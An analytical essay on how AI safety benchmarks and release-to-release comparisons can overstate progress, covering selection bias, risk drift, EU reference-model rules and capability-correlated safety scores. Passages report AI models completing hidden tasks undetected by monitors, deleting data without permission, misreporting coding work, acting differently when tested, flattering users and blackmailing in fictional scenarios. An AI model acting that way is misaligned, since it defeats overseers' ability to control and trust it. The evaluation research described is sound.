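A chatbot's responses vary from one try to the next, so each prompt i makes it fail with some probability pᵢ. Suppose a developer runs the old model once on every prompt and keeps the prompts on which it fails. A prompt then has a probability pᵢ of entering the test. If the developer gives the selected prompts to an equally unsafe model, with the same pᵢ on every prompt, its expected failure rate is

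E[p²] / E[p] = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p]

where E is the average over all the original prompts. For example, take 1,000 prompts, half with a failure probability of 0.02 and half with 0.38, so that the average is 20%. The old model fails on about 10 of the first 500 and 190 of the other 500. Its failure rate on those 200 prompts is 100%, because the developer chose them that way. On a second run it would fail on about 72 of them, or 36%. If the developer released the same model under a new name, it would seem to have got rid of almost two thirds of its failures.

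Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Its size depends on how much of the original result was luck. If every prompt had a 20% chance of failure, chance alone would determine which prompts failed, and the failure rate on the second run would again be about 20%. If the model always failed on some prompts and never on the rest, the failure rate on the second run would be 100%.

Careful developers run the old model again, which removes the effect of luck in the first run. A new model that fails on different prompts still has an advantage. If the new model fails on prompt i with probability qᵢ, its failure rate on the selected set is E[pq] / E[p], which is high only when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. The table continues the example.

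| Model | Failure rate on all prompts | Failure rate on the selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, first run | 20% | 100% |
| Old model, second run | 20% | 36% |
| New model, failures unrelated to the old model's | 20% | 20% |
| New model, strong where the old one was weak and weak where it was strong | 20% | 4% |
| Less safe new model, unrelated failures | 30% | 30% |

The new model in the last row fails 50% more often than the old one but still scores better on the test. Collecting more prompts doesn't fix this. With 1,000 selected prompts, the gap between 36% and 20% is about eight standard errors, so the result would be statistically significant even though users would see no improvement. Real successors probably fall between the second and third rows, since they share much of their training with the models they replace.

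### Are these tests fair to the older model?

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this disadvantage in language models of the generation before chatbots. They used a filtering procedure called AFLite, which trains simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the questions and discards those the classifiers usually get right. They filtered four question sets using each of 18 models in turn, then tested all 18 on the remaining questions.

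The filtered tests were harder. On one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After the researchers filtered the set with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about a third for guessing. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. When the researchers filtered the questions with the same base model being tested, all but the weakest models dropped several places, and none rose. The tested copies had been trained separately from the copies used for filtering, so one unlucky run can't explain the drop. The filter had selected for weaknesses that copies of the same model share.

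Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same thing in a test whose questions people wrote to fool particular models. RoBERTa-Large, the target in the last two of three rounds, scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored near chance. This part of the study covered only two target models, so the evidence is weaker. All the models were small by today's standards, and the tests measured language understanding, not safety.

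The filters also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed. Safety tests have a similar problem when developers use an automatic grader to select the prompts. If a model fails on 1% of prompts and the grader wrongly flags 1% of its safe responses, about half of the collected "failures" are false alarms. The test then over-represents prompts that the grader misjudges as well as prompts that the model fails.

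### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company built its Production Benchmarks around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, so "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". That warning is about the level of the scores, but selecting cases this way can also distort comparisons with earlier models, whose scores OpenAI offers as a guide to relative performance. It is hard to judge how much, because OpenAI doesn't name the models whose failures it used.

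OpenAI does explain the effect on older models for one Astra test, which measures how well a model resists jailbreak attacks. Automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat past GPT models, and OpenAI calls those models' lower scores "expected". Half of the prompts came from an attacker that supplied none of Astra's training data, which is a good check on whether Astra had merely learned to resist the attackers used in its training. The selection effect remains, though, because both halves were aimed at earlier models. A second test is fairer in this respect because its attackers adjust to each model's answers over several turns, and Astra improved on its predecessors there as well.

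The mental-health tests of October 2025 allow a rare comparison between a hard set and real traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the same warning about its new mental-health set. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an updated GPT-5 behaved as desired 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. Failures therefore fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. In real traffic, OpenAI estimated that failures fell by 65% in conversations suggesting psychosis or mania, according to the news report *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns*. Experts who rated difficult conversations found 39% fewer undesired responses from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

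Selection may account for part of the difference between 89% and 65%, but the graders and the mix of conversations also differed, and the 39% refers to an older model. Hard sets also don't always exaggerate improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that compliance for suicide and self-harm rose from 77% to 91%. This is a 61% reduction in failures, close to the 65% OpenAI reported from its own monitoring.

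New models sometimes score worse than their predecessors on these tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Instant scored below GPT-5.3 Instant in six of the eight Production Benchmarks categories. Two of the declines were statistically significant. The share of safe responses fell from 86.7% to 70.3% for gore and from 85.7% to 80.6% for sexual content. A developer should take a decline more seriously than a gain of the same size, because a new model should have an advantage on a test built from older models' failures.

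In the same system card, OpenAI tries to convert a hard-set score into a rate for ordinary use. To measure gender bias, it uses more than 600 prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, was especially biased. It considers these prompts about ten times as hard as normal traffic, so it divides the result by 10. A single divisor can't be right for every model. In the worked example, the old model fails 1.8 times as often on the selected prompts as on all prompts, while a new model whose failures are unrelated to the old one's fails equally often on both. Dividing both models' scores on the selected prompts by 1.8 would give the right rate for the old model but make the new one look almost twice as safe as it is.

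### Humanity's First Exam

Ability tests have the same hidden baseline. To build *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) discarded questions that existing models could answer. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that about 13,000 of 70,000 submissions survived this step and that the best model at launch, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%. The score was low partly because of this filtering.

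Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied the method to questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They ran each candidate question four times on each of five models: two versions of Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. This condition is easy to meet, since even a question that every model answers correctly 99% of the time has an 18% chance of being kept. Each surviving question became the seed of a family of four related ones, and the finished test has 544 questions.

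The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant in a family. Repetition is a strength of this design because, unlike a single run, it shows whether a model fails on a question one time in four or every time.

At the launch in November 2026, Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* described significant progress by leading models over the previous six months. Kelly and colleagues had filtered the questions in May and June, keeping only those on which the models of that time made errors. The questions were not chosen for later models' errors, so some of the progress may come from the filter. Most of it could still be real, but checking would require a fresh set of equally simple questions, chosen without looking at any model's answers. Google is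 now collecting questions that "today's models still get wrong" to keep the test up to date, which will put the models of late 2026 at the same disadvantage.

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a similar update in September 2026, when the maintainers of a rolling version replaced some easy questions with harder ones. Each such change also makes new scores incomparable with earlier ones unless somebody measures how the old and new versions differ.

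### Three remedies

The cleanest remedy is to test both models on new prompts chosen without looking at either model's failures. In the worked example, the old model and an equally unsafe new one would then both score 20%. New prompts of the same kind as the old failures would still put the old model at a disadvantage, because it is weak on that kind.

Another remedy is to collect failures from both models in equal numbers. If both models have a 20% failure rate and their failures are unrelated, each fails on 36% of the prompts it contributed and 20% of the other's, so both score 28%. This compares those two models fairly, but a third model with the same failure rate that contributed no prompts would score 20% and look safer than both. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several models' filters, which could spread the disadvantage more evenly, although it would take more resources and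 still favour questions that people disagree about. They mainly advise against judging how hard a test is by the model that helped to make it.

Developers can also report results on an unselected sample of traffic. OpenAI did this for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree too readily. On a fixed set of prompts that could provoke it, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, a fall of 64%. In a random sample of real responses, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The results were similar, though the fixed set may have understated the improvement. For GPT-5.5 Instant, the two kinds of evidence differed. Its score on emotional reliance (encouraging users to depend on the chatbot) fell from 99.5% to 96.3% on the difficult set, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in online trials. The decline was not statistically significant,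 so chance may explain it.

The largest example compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had both models continue each one from the same point. An automatic monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%), so Astra had 53% fewer. On tasks that OpenAI had picked to provoke dishonesty about coding work, Sol's failure rate was four times Astra's, and in a test with a broken search tool it was ten times Astra's. These larger ratios may still be right, because the tests measure different behaviour, but they are a poor guide to how much safer Astra is in daily work.

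The matched comparison covers only OpenAI's staff and only tasks the company could reconstruct. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol, though the gap in flags remained when OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed such awareness. The flag counts are also small, despite the more than 54,000 tasks. If the counts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%.

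### What hard sets are good for

That last figure is the best argument for hard sets. In a random sample of 1,000 Codex tasks, OpenAI could have expected about 1.3 serious flags for Sol and 0.6 for Astra, far too few to tell the models apart. A thousand prompts on which models fail 20% of the time would give about 200 failures. Developers need those failures to learn what goes wrong, and rerunning the prompts that caused old ones is the natural way to check that a fix has worked and that a later release hasn't undone it.

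Hard sets can also compare two models fairly if the failures came from neither model nor a close relative of either. Several companies could arrange this by testing their models on prompts that an outside developer's model failed. If a developer compares each new model with its predecessor on a set built from the predecessor's failures, every release gets a small advantage, and these advantages can add up over a series of releases.

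## Chains of comparison between successive releases

Developers often argue that a new model is acceptable because the last one was and the new one is no worse, rather than assessing it from scratch. Risk can grow under this argument even when the test is fair to both models, because each comparison allows a small increase and the next one starts from the higher level.

### What each release inherits

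Let L be the highest acceptable risk, and let R₀ and R₁ be the risks of the old and new models. The developer reasons that R₀ ≤ L and R₁ ≤ R₀, so R₁ ≤ L.

The developer tests only whether the new model's risk is no higher than the old model's (R₁ ≤ R₀), and only on measures such as failure rates. It takes the claim that the old model's risk was within the acceptable limit (R₀ ≤ L) from an earlier assessment, along with that assessment's assumptions that the safeguards work, that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, and that the tests cover the ways a model could cause harm. At the next release, the developer starts from R₁ ≤ L, usually without carrying over its uncertainty. A test that finds no difference between models A and B shows only that any difference is too small for that test to detect. The test may therefore find no difference between A and B, or between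 B and C, even when A and C are plainly different.

An assumption carried over from an earlier release can also be false from the start. In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Models released during those eleven months had the same gap, so comparing one with another would not have revealed it.

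### How small increases add up

If each release is 10% riskier than the last, risk after n releases is R₀ × 1.1ⁿ, where R₀ is the first model's risk. After ten releases, risk is about 2.6 times the original. If the first model had half the maximum acceptable risk, the eighth release after it would exceed the limit.

The argument permits risk to rise by 10% with each release, but this is not a forecast. If each release were equally likely to be 10% riskier or 10% safer than the last, the changes would partly cancel, and after ten releases risk would typically be within a factor of about 1.35 of where it began. Steady growth requires something that keeps pushing risk up, such as rising capability or wider use.

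Ordinary tests are too small to catch such increases one at a time. With 1,000 prompts per model and a failure rate of 2%, the standard error of the difference between two models is

√(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.6 percentage points

A rise of 0.5 percentage points is smaller than one standard error, so a release with such a rise usually passes. Six such rises take the failure rate from 2% to 5%. The table shows how likely each release is to produce an increase that is significant at the 5% level, depending on which earlier model the developer compares it with.

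| Release | True failure rate | Chance of detection against the previous release | Chance of detection against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 9% | 54% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 9% | 75% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 8% | 88% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 8% | 96% |

If the developer tests both models afresh each time and compares each release only with the one before, there is about a 56% chance that none of the six rises is significant.

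Larger tests can detect smaller increases, but the number of prompts needed grows quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5%, a developer needs about 14,000 prompts per model. For a 10% relative increase, from 2% to 2.2%, it needs about 80,000. Giving both models the same prompts might halve those figures.

A rule that passes a release unless its failure rate is significantly higher than its predecessor's also favors small tests, since almost no difference is statistically significant with 50 prompts. A stricter rule would require the developer to show that any increase is below a stated margin. This is hard with 1,000 prompts per model. If both models fail on exactly 2% of prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends to 1.2 percentage points, so the developer can rule out only increases of more than about 60% relative to the earlier rate.

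### Anthropic's continuity argument

Anthropic has used this kind of reasoning openly and written about its limits. Its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 might have dangerous goals that it pursued consistently across many situations. People had already used the previous model, Opus 4.5, widely and sometimes for high-stakes work. Anthropic would have expected warning signs if Opus 4.5 had such goals, and had seen none. It considered Opus 4.6 similar enough to Opus 4.5 in training and capability to make such goals very unlikely.

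Anthropic added that this argument could not be used to declare all its future models safe. It depends on experience with an earlier model that had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and showed no significant early warning signs under close observation. Even then, the argument could fail if someone corrupted the new model's training data, or if the old model had bad goals but was too cautious to act on them. Anthropic thought such caution very unlikely at that level of capability. It also tested Opus 4.6 directly and did not base its conclusion on continuity alone.

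METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had private information from Anthropic about how training had changed between the two models. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Opus 4.5's behaviour could not give strong assurance about Opus 4.6, because METR was not convinced that the models were similar enough. METR asked for empirical evidence, such as earlier experiments in which similar changes in scale and training had left a model's behaviour much the same. It classed this as a minor issue and agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is evidence about Opus 4.6 that does not depend on the comparison with Opus 4.5.

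Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, whose lead in capability over Opus 4.6 was larger than the difference between previous releases. Anthropic therefore gave the continuity argument less weight, but still counted it as some evidence. It also had less confidence in its experiments on deliberately misaligned models, because they had used much weaker models. This is the right response to a large jump in capability, but it doesn't help with a series of small jumps, because each new model is close enough to the last for the argument to keep its full weight.

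In June, Anthropic found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong summarising Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, describes an assumption that earlier, less capable models behave similarly because Anthropic trains them in similar ways. The table lists some of the comparisons.

| Date | New model | Compared with | Anthropic's judgement |
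|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Similar enough to make dangerous goals very unlikely |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Larger jump, so continuity counts for less |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Roughly comparable behaviour |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Known misbehaviour implies no elevated risk |

### Updating a risk report claim by claim

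Anthropic publishes comprehensive risk reports regularly, but not for every model. Between reports, each system card explains how the new model changes the latest report's analysis. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (the same model with different safeguards) goes claim by claim through the August report's argument on misalignment.

The first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Mythos 5.1 was the first model to do better than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's tests of this. It scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high on LinuxArena, which measures how often a model completes a hidden task without a monitoring model detecting it. But Anthropic had replaced the monitor in its main system, Opus 4.6, with the stronger Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore compared each model against the monitor in use at the time.

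| Model and monitor | Undetected success, reasoning off | Undetected success, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview against Opus 4.6 | 15% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 against Opus 4.8 | 22% | 13.9% |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining its oversight than Mythos Preview had been when deployed, and it kept that conclusion. Including the better monitor in the comparison is reasonable because the danger depends on both the model and the monitor. Still, the rate of undetected success with reasoning off rose by almost half. A later model could raise the rate by the same proportion, to 32%, and Anthropic could again call the increase insignificant.

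The second claim is that known misbehaviour will cause little harm. For this claim, Anthropic used a different baseline, Mythos 5, and found no elevated risk beyond it. The choice of baseline matters because the same system card reports a slight regression from another recent model, Opus 5, on an automated audit. Anthropic also noted that its evidence about Mythos 5.1's alignment was somewhat weaker than the August evidence about Mythos 5, since its staff had used the newer model less. It judged that the broader claims still held because each rested on several lines of evidence. Four further claims needed no update, and the overall rating did not change from the August report.

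This format shows readers which inherited claims got weaker, against which model, and in some cases by how much. The overall conclusion is harder to check. Anthropic reasons that since no single update implies a significant increase in risk, the total has not changed enough to matter. But several small changes in the same direction can add up to a large one. If risk were the product of three factors and each grew by 10%, the total would grow by 33%. Anthropic gives no figure for how much the argument could weaken before the rating would have to change.

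### The EU rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

Under European rules, a developer's comparison with an earlier model has legal consequences. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), the Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on August 2, 2026.

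Samwald, Bengio and colleagues define a "safe reference model" and a "similarly safe or safer model" in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Each definition has three conditions, and a model must meet all three to qualify. A developer applies the definitions separately to each systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control.

| Model | Condition |
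|---|---|
| Reference | It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received its report |
| Reference | The developer has sufficient visibility into its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards (the Code assumes this for the developer's own models) |
| Reference | There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable |
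| New model | The developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different risk scenario |
| New model | Its scores on relevant, state-of-the-art, light-weight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference's, within a negligible margin of error |
| New model | No known difference from the reference could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that risk is materially higher |

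Developers may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase risk. They must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information.

If a model qualifies, its developer can skip independent external evaluation and need not give outside evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of its risk report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to that report. The developer must still assess the model internally and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

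The benchmark condition is the best protection against drift. A model's benchmark scores must all be no higher than the reference model's, so a clearly more capable model can't qualify. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement by the Code's drafters that named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at publication. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these older models could not serve as references for them.

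It is less clear whether a developer can build a chain. Suppose model A has gone through the full assessment, model B qualifies by comparison with A, and the developer wants to use B as the reference for model C. A reference model must have completed the full assessment itself. When a reference model loses its status, Samwald and colleagues require developers to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for any model that relied on it. This implies that a model with exemptions, such as B, has not completed the full assessment, so the developer would have to compare C with A. That is the better reading, but the appendix does not expressly forbid chains, and a developer could argue that B completed every step that applied to it.

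Other gaps remain even without chains. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can be a reference without having had the full assessment. "Minor", "material" and "negligible" are not defined numerically, and light-weight benchmarks are likely to miss small increases. When a reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

### Biocreep in drug trials

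Drug researchers call this kind of drift biocreep. In a non-inferiority trial, they try to show that a new drug is not worse than an established one by more than a set margin. If the new drug passes and becomes the comparison for the next trial, effectiveness can decline from one generation to the next.

Suppose 20% of patients die without treatment and 10% die with drug A, so A prevents ten deaths per 100 patients. Regulators might let drug B lose up to half of this benefit, which allows a death rate of up to 15%. If drug C may then lose half of B's remaining benefit, its death rate could reach 17.5%, and under the same rule drug D's could reach 18.75%. D would keep only an eighth of A's benefit, although each drug kept half the benefit of the one before. If regulators measured every new drug's loss against A, no drug's death rate could exceed 15%.

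In practice, new drugs do not, on average, lose as much effectiveness as their margins allow. *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials* (Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues, 2010) combined 175 comparisons from 170 trials. The median margin allowed the new treatment a 31% higher risk of a bad outcome, and three such steps would multiply the risk by 2.2. But among the 130 treatments that researchers declared non-inferior, the average risk was 0.995 times that of the standard treatment. Soonawala and colleagues warned that trials with bad results may have gone unpublished.

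Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated series of trials in *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials* and found that biocreep was rare unless the older drug's effect changed between trials. For instance, an antibiotic may work less well than it once did because bacteria have become resistant, so a trial against it sets a lower bar than the researchers think. The same could happen with AI if attackers find new ways around an old model's safeguards. The old model would then be more dangerous than when its developer approved it, and a new model that matched it would be equally dangerous.

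These findings suggest that chains of comparison don't always produce drift, but they are only partly reassuring about AI. Drug researchers must show that any loss is smaller than the margin, whereas an AI developer may report only that it found no significant increase.

### Predicate creep in medical devices

The record for medical devices is worse. In the United States, a manufacturer can get most moderate-risk devices cleared through the 510(k) procedure by showing "substantial equivalence" to a legally marketed device, known as the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market this way. Devices already on sale when the law changed in May 1976 could also serve as predicates, much as models from before July 2025 can be references under the EU Code. Predicate creep is the buildup of changes along such a chain until the newest device differs greatly from the first.

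*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one chain of comparisons from DePuy's ASR XL implant back more than five decades through 95 different devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the implant without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, when data showed that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years.

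Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017), in *Transvaginal mesh failure*, found that 61 surgical mesh products owed their clearance to claimed equivalence with two older products, from 1985 and 1996. They found no evidence of new clinical trial data for any of the 61 at the time of clearance. The manufacturer withdrew the 1996 product in 1999 because of safety problems, but devices descended from it stayed on the market.

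Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) measured the risk more broadly in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, which studied devices subject to the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices whose predicates they could identify, 56 had a predicate with a recall of that class. Devices with such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall as matched controls. The study can't show that the inherited clearance caused the failures, since some kinds of device are more dangerous than others, but it does show that a defect in an earlier device is a useful warning about later devices cleared by comparison with it.

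The difference between drugs and devices is largely in how they are tested. Each drug in a chain of non-inferiority trials gets a new randomised trial in patients, while a manufacturer can often show a device's equivalence from its design and laboratory tests. Most AI releases fall between the two, because developers run many new tests on each model but rarely have a direct measure of the harm it causes.

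### When inherited evidence is sound

Repeating every assessment for every release would take a lot of time and often be pointless. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of a systemic risk. If a small update leaves a model's capabilities unchanged, repeating the work may teach the developer very little, and the evaluators could spend the time on a new model.

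When two models are truly similar, the older model's record can also be better evidence of rare failures in the new one than another small test would be. If both fail seriously once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of catching such a failure. A million real conversations with the older model would produce about ten.

The argument is sound when the developer has tested the first model directly against a risk limit and measures the margin for every later model from that first one. If the first model fails on 2% of requests and the developer allows a total increase of one percentage point, the ceiling stays at 3% however many releases follow. An allowance of half a point per release would instead permit 5% after six releases. Comparing against the first model also makes drift easier to detect, because the increase accumulates while the standard error grows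 only slightly (see the earlier table).

Anthropic's practice partly meets these conditions. It compared Mythos 5.1's covert abilities with those of Mythos Preview, an older model, and its periodic risk reports give it a chance to reassess assumptions that system cards carry forward. Anthropic also says it is likely to redo its analysis for training runs that could plausibly change its assessment, because alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning. If Anthropic stated a limit on the total increase since the last full assessment, it would be clear when a series of small changes required a new one.

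## Safety scores that rise with general capability

A new model is usually more capable than its predecessor, and on some safety tests that alone raises its score. A model that knows more facts, for instance, repeats fewer popular misconceptions, even if its developer did no new safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic check of how many safety tests work this way. It defines safetywashing as presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. It recommends that researchers aim instead for differential safety progress, improving a model's safety more than its other abilities.

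### How *Safetywashing* measured the link

The researchers began with 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each test's results to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that tests with more spread-out scores would not dominate. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most, and took that sum as each model's capability score. Among 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. A very small Qwen model scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

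Next, Ren and colleagues ran the same models on safety benchmarks, arranged the scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between safety and capability. A correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order on both, and −1 means the order is reversed. For comparison, two of the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. The researchers treated anything below 0.4 as low.

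| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with GCG attacks | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
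| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely correlated with capability. Using training compute instead gave similar results, with correlations of 0.82 for ETHICS and 0.83 for TruthfulQA. The strongly negative result for WMDP is expected because the benchmark is a knowledge test scored in reverse. The sycophancy result is more informative because it means that the more capable chat models of the time were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. A separate analysis of base models, which had not yet had chat training, gave almost the same figure.

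Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability. They ask designers to look for safety properties that don't simply follow capability, and developers to claim progress on safety only when safety improves relative to capability. They doubt that rules for using benchmarks, such as comparing safety methods only on the same model, are enough. Researchers once proposed robustness measures that controlled for capability, but later work went back to measures that did not.

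A safety test's scores can correlate highly with capability even if the test measures more than capability. More capable models may really fail less often, or the developers who can afford the largest training runs may also do the most safety training. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, as the researchers acknowledge, because random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

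### Results since 2024

Later studies confirm that many safety scores depend on capability, but the strength and direction of the link vary by test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests were an exception and measured something distinct from capability. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

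Desai and colleagues studied BBQ, which is often the only bias test that developers report for a commercial model. One question mentions that a man and a woman often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.77 with capability for the BBQ questions whose text contains the answer, and they criticised Google DeepMind for reporting such results as a measure of safety.

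Some of the correlation may come from test format. When Desai and colleagues compared pairs of benchmarks, a shared format (such as multiple choice) predicted similar model rankings better than a shared subject did. One multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with open-ended refusal tests.

Tests of AI agents give mixed results. *LPS-Bench* (2026) reports that more capable computer-use agents were generally safer on long tasks, but *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both rated highly for general ability, but Gemini was among the models most inclined to unsafe behaviour, while Claude was much less inclined to it than most other higher-rated models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues gave 21 models fictional scenarios in which the models could blackmail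 someone or leak information. More capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44.

Part of the disagreement may come from how each benchmark scores failed attempts. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score on it of 18 models, though it got only 30% on a difficult four-choice science test, where guessing would give 25%. LPS-Bench leaves out runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, so failing does not raise a weak agent's score.

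A more capable model may be no safer than a less capable one from the same developer. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about applying human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

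### Credit and level

An obvious reply to the charge of safetywashing is that fewer dangerous answers are better for users, even when the reduction comes from greater general capability. A hospital choosing a model, for example, has no reason to care whether a lower error rate came from safety training or from a larger training run.

The hospital needs to know how much risk remains. Ren and colleagues are mostly concerned with whether safety research produced the improvement, which matters for other decisions. If larger models will soon avoid a failure without special effort, funders and researchers can do more good by working on failures that persist or get worse with scale. The cause of the improvement also matters when a company cites its scores as evidence that it takes safety seriously.

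Crediting capability for higher safety scores takes more evidence than a correlation across models. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that higher scores on a general knowledge test went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). When the paper removed each model's average and each language's average, the correlation shrank to −0.03, so a given model was not noticeably safer in the languages where it was unusually knowledgeable. Something else that differs between models and languages, such as the amount of safety training, may explain most of the original link. But the remaining differences in knowledge were probably small, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect.

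A safety score that rises with general capability shows that a model is safer only if the test measures the failure that matters. TruthfulQA meets this condition, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions misinforms fewer people, even if it has only learned more facts. A higher BBQ score doesn't show that a model is safer if the score rose because the model reads the passages more carefully while its prejudices stayed the same.

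The Brier score, which researchers often use to check whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, has a similar fault. It adds a second term to the calibration error, the average of P(1 − P), where P is the chance of being right. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they score 0.09 and 0.24. Lower is better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and calibration error alone.

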